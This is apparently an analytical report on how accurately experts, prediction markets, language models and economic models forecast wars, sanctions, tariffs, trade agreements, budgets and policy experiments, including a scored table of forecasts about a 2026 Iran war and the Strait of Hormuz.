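The factor that forecasters neglected looks obvious in hindsight. After 1991 it seemed clear that Iraqi conscripts would not fight for Kuwait, and after 2022 that Ukrainians would fight for their homes. But knowing that morale matters improves a forecast only if analysts can tell beforehand which army will have high morale. Dupuy tried to measure morale, and his forecast was still several times too high.

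Writers also tend to study the wars that turned out surprisingly. Suppose experts forecast the course of 20 wars, getting 16 roughly right and four badly wrong. If scholars examine only the four failures, their readers will see a failure rate of 100% when the true rate is 20%. The National Interest's *Why Did the Experts Fail to Predict Russia's Invasion of Ukraine?* (2024) responded to the CSIS study by saying that the beginning, course and end of wars are inherently hard to predict. That may be true, but a collection of failures can't establish that wars are inherently hard to predict or that experts are incompetent.

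The same problem can make a forecaster look more accurate than they are. The Dupuy Institute, which grew out of Dupuy's firm, says it correctly predicted casualty rates in the Gulf War, the 1995 intervention in Bosnia and the Iraq insurgency. An outsider can't judge that record without knowing how many other forecasts it made and how close a forecast had to be to count as correct. The margin allowed matters a great deal for the Gulf War, because various figures were attributed to Dupuy before it began.

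When many people make different forecasts, someone is likely to be nearly right by luck. Mearsheimer gave one of the most optimistic forecasts of the Gulf War in 1991 and became known for getting it right. He had good reason for optimism, because he correctly judged that the American army was much better than the Iraqi one. But after such an easy victory, whoever had been most optimistic would have looked wise. Judging how much of his success was due to skill would require his forecasts of several wars.

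Many experts may also be wrong because of one shared mistake. Strachan suggests that analysts accepted ideas from one another, and America's allies accepted ideas from the United States, without examining them. If 30 analysts all relied on the same view of Russia's army, their 30 wrong forecasts are not much stronger evidence about expert judgment than one would be.

None of the studies of these three wars scores a complete set of pre-war forecasts. Anderson compares only two organisations, and Cohen and O'Brien concentrate on prominent analysts who were wrong. Mandel and Barnes come closest to a full record. They scored forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, but those covered many subjects besides war.

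A fairer study would select forecasts by a rule that doesn't depend on how they turned out. Researchers might collect every forecast made by a fixed list of newspapers, think tanks and government agencies in the three months before each war since 1990. They would have to include wars that went as expected. They would then compare each forecast with a baseline, such as the typical length or death toll of similar earlier wars.

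Even a complete collection of published forecasts would omit those that experts kept to themselves. In January 2003, Brookings noted that analysts were warier of estimating casualties than they had been before the 1991 war. If those who feared being wrong again kept quiet, the published forecasts would come disproportionately from the most confident people.

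## Forecasts made before and during the 2026 Iran war

Most surviving expert forecasts of the wars in Kuwait, Iraq and Ukraine are scattered statements without probabilities. Forecasts of the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 are much better documented, because traders and forecasting groups published dated probabilities throughout.

### The war so far

The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and his son Mojtaba succeeded him. Iran fired missiles or drones at all six Arab Gulf states on the first day, according to *How the Iran War Confirmed, Contradicted, and Complicated U.S. Policy* (Ewers and Tabatabai, 2026). On 4 March, Iran declared the Strait of Hormuz closed, cutting off a route that had carried about a fifth of the world's oil. Pakistan mediated a ceasefire on 7 April, and Iran declared the strait "fully open" ten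 days later, but the reopening failed amid naval clashes and an American blockade (Armani, 2026, *How Polymarket Priced the 2026 Iran/Hormuz Crisis*).

In mid-June Iran and the United States reached a preliminary deal, and The Jakarta Post's *'Progress', say mediators, after Iran-US talks towards ending war* (2026) reported the start of a two-month negotiating period. The talks collapsed on 7 July, and weeks of bombardment followed until a pause, which ABC7's *Mediators see progress in diplomatic efforts to halt Iran war* (2026) described at the end of the month.

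There was still no settlement in early December. CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* reported on 4 December that Iran was insisting on seven conditions for reopening the strait. The US Navy was blockading Iranian ports and escorting other countries' tankers, and Donald Trump argued that he needed neither a deal nor renewed military action. But American aircraft were hitting missile sites along the strait, according to International Business Times' *Iran Has Stepped Up Attacks in the Strait of Hormuz* (2026). EconoTimes' *Hormuz Transponder-Visible Crossings Fall to 6% of Prewar Baseline* (2026) cites a count of 33 attacks on commercial ships in November.

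### Scoring the forecasts

The prices below from the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi were reported by Armani, Improve the News' *Will the Strait of Hormuz Shipping Return to Normal Operations* (2026) and the economics blog Econbrowser (2026). People forecast on the website Metaculus without betting money, and one of its questions was *Will shipping traffic through the Strait of Hormuz return to normal* (2026). The Swift Centre is a group of professional forecasters whose director, Newport (2026), published their estimates.

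The table also includes a forecast from the Australian bank CommBank, in *Strait of Hormuz could reopen a month earlier than expected* (2026), and a Bloomberg Economics oil price scenario quoted in Econbrowser's *Closing the Strait of Hormuz?* (2026). Two more forecasts come from the political scientist Robert Pape, whose forecast is listed in *Eight for Eight* (2026), and an investment commentator, who later retracted his in *Getting It Wrong*. Forecasts without a probability have no Brier score.

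| Date (2026) | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 February | Pape | US bombing will not topple Iran's government, and Iran will take control of the strait | Both happened | None |
| 27 February | Polymarket | 23% that Iran closes the strait | Closed in early March | 0.59 |
| 28 February | Polymarket | 72% that Iran closes the strait | Closed in early March | 0.08 |
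| Around the start of the war | *Getting It Wrong* | The war will last "weeks rather than months" | Unresolved after nine months | None |
| 5 March | Bloomberg Economics | Oil at $108 a barrel if the strait closes completely | $118 on 31 March, with the strait partly closed | None |
| 24 March | Swift Centre | 30% that over 1,000 US troops deploy into Iran before 31 May | No | 0.09 |
| 14 April | Kalshi | 21% that traffic is normal before 1 May | No | 0.04 |
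| 17 April | Polymarket | 77% that traffic is normal by 31 May | No | 0.59 |
| Mid-June | Metaculus | 68% that traffic is normal on any day before September | Yes | 0.10 |
| 6 August | CommBank | 55% that a deal to reopen the strait comes by early September | No | 0.30 |
| 17 August | Kalshi | 8% that the strait reopens by the start of October | No | 0.01 |

All of these forecasts concern one war, so the scores can't show which forecaster is best. They are more useful for seeing which parts of the war people found hard to predict.

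Once the war had begun, Polymarket's traders predicted one of its second-order effects, the closing of the strait, fairly well. If they believed that Iran would close the strait only if attacked, their prices of 23% on 27 February, the day before the war, and 72% on its first day imply that they had put the chance of an imminent attack at about a third (0.23 ÷ 0.72 = 0.32). On this reading, their high error on 27 February came mainly from doubt about whether the United States and Israel would attack. The calculation is rough, because traders also learned from the first day's news how large the attack was.

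A forecast can also be correct but give little warning. On a Metaculus question that ADQ (2025) posted, *Will the Strait of Hormuz be closed before 2026?*, 60 forecasters gave a 2% chance. The strait was not closed by the deadline, but it closed about nine weeks later.

Traders had more trouble predicting how long the closure would last. On 17 April, when Iran announced the reopening, they gave a 77% chance that traffic would be normal by the end of May. About a week earlier, according to a Reuters report quoted by Improve the News, US intelligence had warned that Iran was unlikely to reopen the strait soon because the strait was its only real leverage. The intelligence warning was more accurate, at least for the following two months. Polymarket's price on 17 April came from only $277,000 of trading, compared with $2.6 million on the day Iran declared the strait closed.

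Metaculus' forecasters did better in June. Just after the preliminary deal, 54 of them gave a 68% chance that traffic would return to normal on at least one day before September, and by 11 July Metaculus had resolved the question as "yes". But the recovery was short. Only seven ships crossed on 10 September, according to Al-Monitor's *Hormuz shipping traffic falls to single digits, data shows* (2026). The June forecast was good, but a shipping company would have planned badly if it had read the forecast as meaning that the strait would be open in September.

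On 10 June, FutureSearch (2026), a company that uses AI to make forecasts, had given only a 28% chance that the seven-day average would exceed 60 crossings before September. It reasoned that peace talks had stalled and that clearing mines would take about 30 days. The governments announced their deal within a week. The two forecasts aren't directly comparable, because the Metaculus forecasters knew about the deal when they gave their 68%, and a single normal day may be easier to reach than a high weekly average.

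The Swift Centre's forecasters expected traffic to recover about three weeks after the United States withdrew or stopped fighting indefinitely, and gave a 90% chance that it would recover within eight weeks. If the April ceasefire met that condition, the forecast did badly, because eight weeks later, on 2 June, Octagon AI (2026) described daily crossings in single digits. But the ceasefire soon gave way to clashes and a blockade, so the forecasters could reasonably say the condition was never met.

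They also gave a 35% chance that the United States or the European Union would fall into recession in 2026, compared with a base rate of 10% to 15%. That forecast remains open until the year's economic data are complete. Kalshi's market on a reopening by the end of December, priced at 33% in August, is also unresolved.

### Oil prices and the meaning of "closed"

Bloomberg Economics' scenario put oil at $108 a barrel, about 8% below the actual peak. Brent crude, the international benchmark, rose from $72 just before the war to $118 at the end of March. It then fell to $90 by mid-April and was back at about $108 in mid-September, according to Pape (2026), in *Iran's October Surprise*. The scenario estimated the size of the spike but not how long it would last, and it assumed a complete closure, but the closure was never quite complete.

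Iran let its own cargoes and some friendly ships through the strait. Tan (2026), in *Vessels trickle through Strait of Hormuz as Middle East conflict persists*, reported that Gulf producers were sending out tankers with their tracking transponders off. The Levant Files' *Battle of the Blockades Leaves Tehran Running Out of Time* (2026), summarising the Wall Street Journal, reported that 7.5 million barrels of oil a day were still leaving the region in early September, more than 40% of the prewar volume.

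The market contracts were based on the number of ships crossing the strait, not the barrels of oil they carried. Polymarket's contract treated the strait as closed if International Monetary Fund data showed that Iran's actions had cut the seven-day average of crossings by at least 80%. Such data largely miss ships that hide their positions. Someone who correctly predicted that the strait would still count as closed in September could therefore have badly overestimated the shortage of oil.

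### What American analysts expected

Ewers and Tabatabai, who specialise in Middle East policy, compared the war's first weeks with what American analysts had long assumed. The analysts had expected Iran's government to survive the killing of its leaders, and it did. US planners had always considered that Iran might close the strait in a conflict, though most analysts thought it would do so only as a last resort. Analysts had also expected Iran to spare Gulf states that stayed out of the war, particularly Oman, but Iran attacked them all.

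As before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, policymakers seem to have made little use of the warnings they had. Ewers and Tabatabai write that the Trump administration appeared to assume that killing Iran's leaders would bring down the government, and that it had not prepared for the strait to close. However, Ewers and Tabatabai were assessing their own profession from memory, without a list of dated forecasts.

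One of their verdicts also came too early. In April they counted as an error analysts' forecast that Iran's allies would join the fighting in force, because Yemen's Houthis had mostly stayed out. By August the Houthis were blockading shipping in the Red Sea, according to CommBank.

### Language models in the first week

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, tested how well five language models could forecast the early stages of the war. The models' training data ended before the war began, so they could not have memorised the outcomes. The researchers chose 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March, including the first strikes and Qatar's decision to halt gas production. For each moment, they gave the models news articles published up to then and asked three to five questions with checkable answers, 42 in total.

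Two researchers read every response and recorded the probability it gave. The study's score is 1 minus the average gap between the probability and the outcome. Higher is better, and always answering "50%" scores 0.50. The models averaged 0.72, ranging from 0.63 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to 0.75 for Gemini 3.1 Flash and Qwen 3.5.

| Subject | Questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Economic effects | 9 | 0.79 |
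| Outbreak and first retaliation | 13 | 0.74 |
| Spread to new countries and targets | 13 | 0.67 |
| Political signals and leadership | 7 | 0.67 |

The models did worst, at 0.18, on whether Iran would withdraw from its commitments not to build nuclear weapons. They rated it likely, but it had not happened when the study ended. Their lowest score on the economic questions was 0.34, on whether international navies would escort merchant ships, though that question is about political decisions.

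Li and colleagues suggest that economic effects follow clearer chains of cause and effect than political choices do. That is plausible, but the economic questions may have been easier. One was whether attacks on an oil refinery and a tanker could make oil prices volatile. The study did not compare its results with a baseline, such as assuming the war would keep escalating, or with people's answers to the same questions.

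The study's scoring method, unlike the Brier score, rewards exaggeration. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 70% scores 0.58 on average, and one who says 100% scores 0.70. Li and colleagues acknowledge that bold answers can inflate the scores and advise against using them to rank the models.

Li and colleagues allowed at least a week for each event to happen and counted anything that had not happened by mid-March, when they were writing, as a "no". Many questions gave no deadline, so a model could lose points for reasonably forecasting that American ground troops might arrive within months. Some questions also overlapped: two were about the closure of Middle Eastern airspace and several were about whether the war would spread, so a model could earn points many times for one correct judgment about escalation.

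The material used for the forecasts also seems to have included some later news. When asked on 28 February whether Iran would retaliate, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a 95% chance and cited reports that Iran had already struck American bases. It also mentioned that Mojtaba Khamenei had become supreme leader, which the study's timeline dates to 3 March. A likely cause is that news sites update articles without changing the publication time.

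The study also included unscored questions about how long the war would last. Before the first strikes, every model predicted a fairly quick settlement. By 6 March, they typically predicted a fragile pause in four to eight weeks and a lasting settlement only after months or years. The April ceasefire came less than five weeks later. Gemini also wrongly predicted that hostilities would end within three to six months.

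### Robert Pape's eight correct forecasts

Pape argues that bombing a weaker country strengthens its resistance and draws the attacker into further escalation. On 25 October, he listed eight forecasts about the conflict since June 2025 and said that all had come true. Some were impressive. Three days before the war, he wrote that bombing would not bring down Iran's government and that Iran would take control of the strait. He had a strong base rate for the first claim, since he had found no case among more than 40 in which air power alone toppled a government.

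The list does not include Pape's forecast from the week before. He had put the chance of a major American strike before the US elections on 3 November at 70% and called 25 October to 2 November the most dangerous period, according to a Newsmax story relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *美学者：特朗普有70%概率在11月3日前打击伊朗* (2026). In the list, he instead wrote that the danger would begin after the election and that he had never claimed to time a war "to the day or the week".

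That forecast was still open on 25 October, so he had a reason to leave it out. But the election passed without such a strike, and on 18 November Raw Story's *Trump's last 11 days have one expert deeply alarmed* (2026) reported that he was still warning of a wider war. The forecast scores 0.49. One miss at 70% is not a serious failure, but it would have ended his run of successes.

Pape also named several periods of danger, and someone who names enough periods will probably be right about one of them. At the end of August, he discussed a window from 3 November to 3 January on a WRKdefined podcast. In October he moved the danger to before the election, then back to after it. At the end of November, Raw Story's *Trump has 60 days to avoid global economic firestorm* (2026) quoted him as saying that the next sixty days would be decisive, which extends the period to late January.

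The eight forecasts also overlap, so they are not eight separate tests. The forecasts that the June talks would collapse and that Iran would take the military initiative came from the same post, and Pape dates both outcomes to 7 July. Two others were about Iran and its allies restricting oil exports in September. Most of the eight had no probability or firm deadline.

The list also makes at least one forecast sound firmer than its public wording. According to the list, Pape predicted that the June talks would collapse "almost immediately". The free part of his original post, *Uncertain Deal* (2026), says that the deal "remains highly uncertain", and the rest is paywalled. The talks lasted about three weeks, during which traffic through the strait briefly returned to normal.

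As with the Dupuy Institute's successes, outsiders can't judge Pape's list without knowing how many other forecasts he made. *Getting It Wrong* reports a failure instead. About two weeks into the war, the commentator who wrote it withdrew his forecast that the war would matter little to investors, although he pointed out that the phrase "weeks rather than months" meant no one could prove him wrong until at least May.

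## Predicting the effects of sanctions, tariffs and other economic measures

The language models that forecast the start of the Iran war did best on economic questions, but those may have been easier. Economists have made such forecasts for decades and usually publish their assumptions, so others can look for where a bad forecast went wrong.

### How economists build a forecast

Economists begin with a baseline path, the course they expect the economy to take without the policy. They then estimate how people, companies and other governments will respond, and use those responses to forecast a second path. The difference between the two paths is the policy's forecast effect. The baseline path is itself a forecast, rather than a simple rule such as "no change", and it can be wrong.

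The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) prepares economic and budget projections for the US Congress. Its baseline assumes that current laws, including changes already scheduled in them, will generally stay in place (CBO, 2025). In 2025, CBO estimated that new tariffs would raise inflation by an average of 0.4 percentage points in 2025 and 2026 and leave output 0.6% lower by 2035 than it had forecast in January, according to the National Taxpayers Union. These are estimates of the tariffs' effects, so nobody can check them just by looking up inflation or output.

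Suppose economists expect the economy to grow by 2% without a tariff and think the tariff will reduce growth by one percentage point, so they forecast 1%. The economy then grows by 2%. The forecast could be wrong because the tariff had no effect on growth, because it did reduce growth by one point but the economy would otherwise have grown by 3%, or because the government dropped the tariff after a month.

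### Sanctions on Russia

In January 2022 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) expected Russia's economy to grow. By April, after Russia had invaded Ukraine and Western governments had imposed sanctions, the IMF expected a deep recession. The table compares both forecasts, as reported in Interfax's *IMF forecasts Russian economy will shrink 8.5% in 2022*, with rounded later estimates.

| | 2022 | 2023 | Output in 2023 compared with 2021 |
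|---|---|---|---|
| IMF forecast, January 2022 | +2.8% | +2.1% | 5% higher |
| IMF forecast, April 2022 | −8.5% | −2.3% | 11% lower |
| Later estimates | About −1% | About +4% | About 3% higher |

The April forecast implied that Russia's output would be about 15% below the level forecast in January by 2023. The actual shortfall was about 2%.

A change of policy can't explain this, because the sanctions became harsher than the IMF had assumed. The IMF had assumed that any further sanctions would exempt energy, according to Export Finance Australia's *World—Multiple economic headwinds raise recession risk*. bne IntelliNews' *IMF cuts Russia’s growth outlook to -8.5% in 2022* (2022) reported a warning from the IMF's chief economist that including oil and gas could double the fall in output to 17% by 2023. The European Union banned most Russian oil from December 2022 and the G7 countries tried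 to cap its price, but Russia's economy grew in 2023.

The error more likely came from responses to the sanctions. The IMF expected sanctions to sever trade ties, impair Russia's financial system and damage confidence. But Russia earned unusually large export revenues in 2022, when energy prices were high and Europe was still buying. As European purchases fell, Russia sold more oil to India and China, at a discount. It replaced Western goods with Chinese ones or bought them through countries such as Turkey. The government also spent heavily on weapons and soldiers' pay, which raised measured output. Their contributions are hard to separate because oil revenue helped pay for the war and rerouted trade supplied the arms factories with parts.

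The shortfall of 2% combines the effect of sanctions with that of war spending, which was pushing output up, so without sanctions Russia might have ended well above the January path. The IMF's forecast of output was badly wrong, but its estimate of the damage from sanctions may have been less so. Output is also a poor measure of welfare in wartime, since a tank that Ukraine destroys a week after delivery adds to Russia's output without making any Russian better off.

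Sanctions can also hurt the countries that impose them. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook, April 2022* predicted that the war in Ukraine would slow global growth and add to inflation. *Do Sanctions Backfire?* (Rios, Barba and Gianmoena, 2026) used data from 129 countries to estimate what would have happened in the sanctioning countries without the sanctions. It found a significant extra rise in prices after 2022 but no robust evidence of lost output per person. Many of these countries had relied on Russian gas, so part of the price rise may have come from Russia cutting supplies.

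### The US tariffs of 2025

On 2 April 2025 Donald Trump announced tariffs on imports from nearly every country, and many economists cut their forecasts for the American economy. The table includes the Wall Street Journal's surveys of economists, reported by Economist Writing Every Day's *How Good Were 2025 Forecasts?* and GlobeSt (2026), and a forecast of falling output published by FXStreet (2025). The CBO projection comes from American Action Forum's *How CBO's Latest Economic Projections Compare to Other Forecasts*. The Budget Lab at Yale University assumed that the announced tariffs would last when it made the price forecast, which Blockworks reported in *US economy braces for the largest tariffs in over a century*.

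| Date (2025) | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Wall Street Journal survey | Growth of about 2% in 2025 | 2.3% (estimate from January 2026) |
| April | Wall Street Journal survey | Growth of 0.8% in 2025 | 2.3% |
| 8 April | FXStreet | Output begins to shrink in the third quarter | Grew at an annual rate of 4.3% |
| April | Budget Lab | Tariffs raise prices by 2.1% to 2.6% | About 0.8% by February 2026, leaving out food and energy |
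| September | CBO | Growth of 1.4% in 2025 | 2.3% |

Economists' forecasts of 2025 growth were more accurate before they had seen the tariffs than afterwards. Moore (2025), in *The Economists Got 2025 All Wrong*, blames the errors on hostility to Trump. But the economists surveyed in January had come close on both growth and inflation, so a political bias would have had to appear suddenly in April.

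Part of the explanation is that the announced policy never fully took effect. On 9 April the government added 125 percentage points to its tariffs on many Chinese goods, and in mid-May it removed 115 of them. Minton, Ray and Somale (*Detecting Tariff Effects on Consumer Prices in Real Time*, 2026) count those 115 points as having no effect on prices, because goods take about a month to arrive from China by sea and the tariff did not apply to goods already on the way. After the May cut, the Budget Lab lowered its estimate of the yearly cost to a household from about $3,400 to about $2,200, according to Scripps News.

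Even the tariffs that stayed in force brought in much less than their official rates implied. In *The Incidence of Tariffs*, Gopinath and Neiman (2025) calculated from customs revenue that importers were paying an average of 14.1% at the end of September 2025, when the average official rate was 27.4%. The rates differed because some goods were still at sea, others were exempt, and some importers evaded the tariffs. Companies also filed the paperwork that lets goods from Canada and Mexico in duty-free for nearly 90% of those imports by September 2025, up from less than half in 2024. Neiman told Axios (*Why the impact of tariffs may not be what you think*, 2026) that if the shock was half as large as expected, the effect on prices should be about half as large too.

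FXStreet's forecast of a downturn was wrong even though it assumed an average tariff of 15%, which was almost exactly right. Output grew strongly in the quarter when it was supposed to start shrinking. The forecast probably underestimated how much the economy would have grown without the tariffs. Investment in artificial intelligence made up about 40% of growth in 2025 through August, according to a Federal Reserve estimate cited by Brookings. Frankel (2025), in *Why didn’t Trump’s tariffs crash the economy in 2025?*, suggests that the tariffs may have reduced incomes while the AI boom fully offset the loss.

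Economists had also feared that other governments would retaliate, but most trading partners other than China did not. Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal (2026), in *Tariffs in 2025*, estimate that the tariffs' net effect on American welfare was between a loss of 0.13% of GDP and a gain of 0.10%, because wage gains and government revenue roughly offset the losses to consumers. The gain assumes that the tariffs improved the prices at which America trades with other countries. On that assumption, if every country had retaliated with matching tariffs, the gain would have become a loss of 0.34%. Their model leaves out uncertainty about future tariffs, which may have been one of the larger costs.

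### Why the price forecasts did better

Predicting the direct effect of a tariff on prices takes little more than arithmetic. Suppose a washing machine sells for $1,000 and contains $300 of imports that now face an extra 20% tariff. If everyone in the supply chain passes on the cost dollar for dollar, the price rises by $60, or 6%. Minton and colleagues at the Federal Reserve did this calculation for 59 categories of goods. The predicted increases ranged from almost nothing for books to about 8% for some appliances. They deliberately left out second-order effects such as retaliation and changes in wages.

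They then checked whether prices had risen most where their calculations predicted the largest increases. Three months after a tariff took effect, prices had risen by about half the predicted amount, and after seven months by the full amount. By February 2026 the tariffs had raised the prices of goods other than food and energy by 3.1%. With services included, the increase was 0.8%.

The Budget Lab's forecasts also look better when adjusted for the tariffs importers actually paid. PYMNTS's *American Consumers Facing Highest Tariff Rate in 90 Years* reported the Lab's September 2025 estimate that an average tariff of 17.9% would raise prices by 1.7%. Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal put the actual average in December at 12.5%, weighting imports by their 2024 shares, up from 2.4% before the tariff increases. Scaling the forecast down to match that rise gives a price increase of about 1.1%, not far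 above the 0.8% that Minton and colleagues found.

Economists also correctly expected Americans to pay most of the cost. Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal estimate that 90% of the tariffs showed up in the prices that importers paid, and Gopinath and Neiman put the figure at 92%. However, the dollar fell significantly in 2025, whereas most models imply that tariffs strengthen a country's currency.

Economists still disagree about when the price increases occurred. Mehrotra and Waugh (2026), in *Initially delayed, the pass-through of tariffs to consumer prices has arrived*, found almost no link between tariffs and unusual inflation across categories of goods up to December 2025, but a clear one by July 2026. The Dallas Fed estimates that the effect on annual inflation had already peaked in February. The disagreement may come partly from how computers are treated. Minton and colleagues rank information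 processing equipment among the goods most exposed to tariffs, whereas Mehrotra and Waugh describe video and computer equipment as largely free of tariffs and attribute its soaring prices to demand from the AI industry. If Mehrotra and Waugh are right, the 0.8% estimate may include some of the AI boom's effect on prices.

Nobody can now fully test the longer forecasts, because the policy they describe has ended. The Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs in February 2026. In November the government announced new ones to restore roughly the same rates from January, according to Newman's *Trump Is Raising Prices, Again* (2026). Annual inflation had by then reached 3.8% (Common Dreams, *Data Shows Inflation Jumped Last Month as Trump Unveils Sweeping New Tariffs*, 2026), but that doesn't show that the warnings of April 2025 were right. Since the start of the Iran war, energy prices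 have contributed more to excess inflation and tariffs have contributed less, according to Central Banking's *Tariff-induced inflation pressure begins to recede in US*.

### NAFTA and the limits of trade models

The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) removed most tariffs between the United States, Canada and Mexico from 1994. Economists had forecast its effects with applied general equilibrium models, which divide each country's economy into industries that buy from one another. The modeller first chooses settings that reproduce a real year's output, trade and tariffs. One important setting is how readily buyers switch between domestic and foreign goods. The modeller then lowers the tariffs, and the computer finds the new prices and wages at which supply equals demand in every market.

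Four teams' models implied that NAFTA would raise welfare by 2% to 5% of GDP in Mexico, by about 0.1% in the United States and not at all in Canada (Kehoe and Kehoe, *Capturing NAFTA's Impact With Applied General Equilibrium Models*). Timothy Kehoe later compared three of the most prominent models with what happened, and found that they had drastically underestimated the growth of trade and missed much of the difference between industries (Kehoe 2003, *An Evaluation of the Performance of Applied General Equilibrium Models*).

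In *Quantitative Trade Models*, Kehoe, Pujolas and Rossbach (2016) repeated the test with a newer model by the economists Caliendo and Parro. They used the tariff changes that governments actually made, so a change of policy can't explain the model's errors. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual export growth across 20 industries. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, 0 means no relationship, and a negative correlation means that exports tended to grow most where the model predicted the least growth.

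| Exports | Newer trade model | Least-traded products rule |
|---|---|---|
| Canada to Mexico | −0.46 | 0.25 |
| Canada to United States | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| Mexico to Canada | −0.68 | 0.83 |
| Mexico to United States | −0.17 | 0.33 |
| United States to Canada | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| United States to Mexico | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| Average | −0.01 | 0.33 |

The rule in the last column uses only the share of each industry's exports that consisted of products traded in small amounts before the agreement. The larger that share, the more growth the rule predicts. Between Mexico and Canada, where the model did worst, exports of the least-traded products grew by 206% relative to GDP, and exports of other products grew by 56%. The model had no mechanism for such growth in little-traded products.

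Kehoe and colleagues also used four later trade agreements to test a standard model that governments use. The correlation between its predictions and the actual results averaged zero across eight flows of exports. The simple rule averaged 0.49 and did better than the model on every flow. They had to set aside some industries that unrelated events had transformed. Fracking, for instance, raised petroleum's share of American exports to Chile from 2% to 34%. Shocks like this make any trade forecast less accurate, but they affected both the rule and the model, and the rule still did better.

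The rule predicts which industries' exports will grow most, but not whether a country will be better off. A model could get the industries wrong and the total gain roughly right, but it would be of little use to a government that wanted to know which towns would lose factories. The problem may also be specific to trade, since Kehoe and colleagues report that the same kind of model predicted the effects of a tax reform in Spain well.

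### The US budget office's record

These are all single cases that economists chose to study, whereas CBO reviews its own projections every year, whether or not they were accurate. The table shows the typical size of its errors and the errors in its June 2024 projections for fiscal year 2025 (CBO 2026).

| Item | Average error in past years | Error for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Social Security pensions | 1% | Under 0.5% |
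| Defence spending | 1% | 1% too high |
| Medicare (health care for older people) | 3% | 5% too low |
| Individual income taxes | 8% | 6% too low |
| Interest on the national debt | 11% | 5% too high |
| Corporate income taxes | 18% | 9% too low |
| Customs duties | 9% | 61% too low |

The office forecasts most accurately when a law fixes the outcome and people's behaviour hardly changes it within a year. For example, it can count pensioners and apply the benefit formula, much as Minton and colleagues could multiply a tariff by the imported share of a product. Corporate taxes are harder to forecast because they depend on profits, which move with the whole economy. Growth after a tariff, or Russia's output under sanctions, is even harder to forecast because it also depends on how companies and foreign governments adapt to something they have rarely faced before.

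CBO's error on customs duties came almost entirely from the new tariffs, which it had not included because it does not try to predict policy changes. The government collected $195 billion, against a projection of $76 billion. Excluding customs duties, CBO's January 2025 projection of the deficit was off by only $13 billion, out of nearly $2 trillion. That accuracy was partly luck, because CBO had underestimated revenue by $89 billion and spending by $102 billion, and the two errors nearly cancelled out.

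The Congressional Budget Office's (CBO) past projections are better evidence of how well it predicts what would happen without a new policy than of how well it predicts a policy's effects. When Congress passes a law after a projection, CBO adds its own estimate of the law's cost to the projection before comparing it with the actual result. If revenue falls short, CBO may have misjudged how taxpayers would respond to the law or how the economy would have done without it, and total revenue isn't enough to tell which.

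## Predicting the results of policy experiments

A randomised trial can separate a policy's effect from everything else that influences the outcome. Researchers randomly assign people, schools or villages to receive the policy or go without it, so at the start the groups differ only by chance. The group without the policy, called the control group, shows what would have happened otherwise. If 43% of people who receive a reminder get vaccinated, compared with 40% of the control group, the estimated effect is three percentage points. Someone who predicted a three-point increase made a good causal forecast, even if they misjudged both vaccination rates.

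Researchers mostly judge forecasts of policy experiments by their correlation with the actual effects, which shows whether a forecaster can tell stronger treatments from weaker ones, and by their average error, which shows how far off the forecasts are in size. They usually compare this error with the error from guessing "no effect" every time.

A forecaster can rank policies correctly and still misjudge the size of their effects. Suppose four reminders raise vaccination rates by 1, 2, 3 and 4 percentage points, and an expert forecasts 4, 8, 12 and 16. The correlation between forecasts and results is 1, but the average error is 7.5 points, three times the 2.5 points from guessing "no effect" for every reminder. The forecasts would help a policymaker choose which reminder to send, but could mislead them about whether any of the reminders is worth the cost.

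### How well academics predict

*Predicting Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2018) asked 208 academic experts to forecast how 15 treatments would change people's effort at the dull task of pressing two keys in turn. Some treatments offered money and others tried to motivate people without it. The experts' average forecast came close to the results and was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. Experts with more citations, higher rank or more relevant experience were no more accurate.

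The experts predicted the effect sizes better than non-experts did, but ranked the treatments no better. DellaVigna and Pope also used signs such as effort and ability to identify some non-experts who then outperformed the experts on new forecasts. As in Tetlock's study of political experts, credentials were a poor guide to who would forecast well.

Experts did worse in large trials led by Katherine Milkman, a behavioural scientist at the University of Pennsylvania. Her teams tested many interventions at once on similar people. One trial tried to get gym members to exercise more, and another tried to get pharmacy customers vaccinated against flu. Experts could not tell beforehand which interventions would work best in either trial. In *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, Bowen (2022) analysed behavioural scientists' forecasts from five studies, including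 these two trials. The scientists were never more accurate than simple models and rules of thumb, and often less accurate. They also consistently overestimated how well the interventions would work.

A much larger collection of forecasts comes from the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers invite predictions about studies whose results are not yet known. It lists 150 studies and more than 76,000 predictions. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) examined the first 100 projects, 66 of which had results. Forecasters again overestimated the effects on average, but the average forecast was a good guide to which effects would be larger. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in a study's field did not help, and more confident forecasters were less accurate.

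These results conflict less than they seem to. Averaging cancels out many individual errors, so a group's average forecast can be accurate even when most of its members' forecasts aren't, but averaging can't remove an error that everyone shares, such as overestimating the effects of interventions. A government could correct for that error by scaling the average forecast down, once it had compared enough past forecasts with actual results to know by how much.

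### Why some experiments are easier to predict

The effects of familiar treatments are easier to forecast. Almost everyone has some idea of how people respond to higher pay, but few have any experience comparing the effects of different wordings of a text message.

Treatments are also easier to rank when their effects differ widely. A rough understanding is enough to rank a treatment that raises vaccination rates by 20 percentage points above one that raises them by one point, but if every treatment raises them by between one and two points, ranking the treatments takes detailed knowledge that may not exist.

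Noise in the trial itself limits how well anyone can score. Each measured effect is the true effect plus an error from the luck of who ended up in which group. For a forecaster who somehow knew every true effect exactly, the expected correlation with the measured effects would be about

r = σ / √(σ² + s²)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true effects, a measure of how widely they are spread, and s is the typical size of the chance error.

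| Spread of true effects (σ) | Chance error (s) | Correlation for a perfect forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1 point | 0.98 |
| 1 point | 1 point | 0.71 |
| 0.5 points | 1 point | 0.45 |

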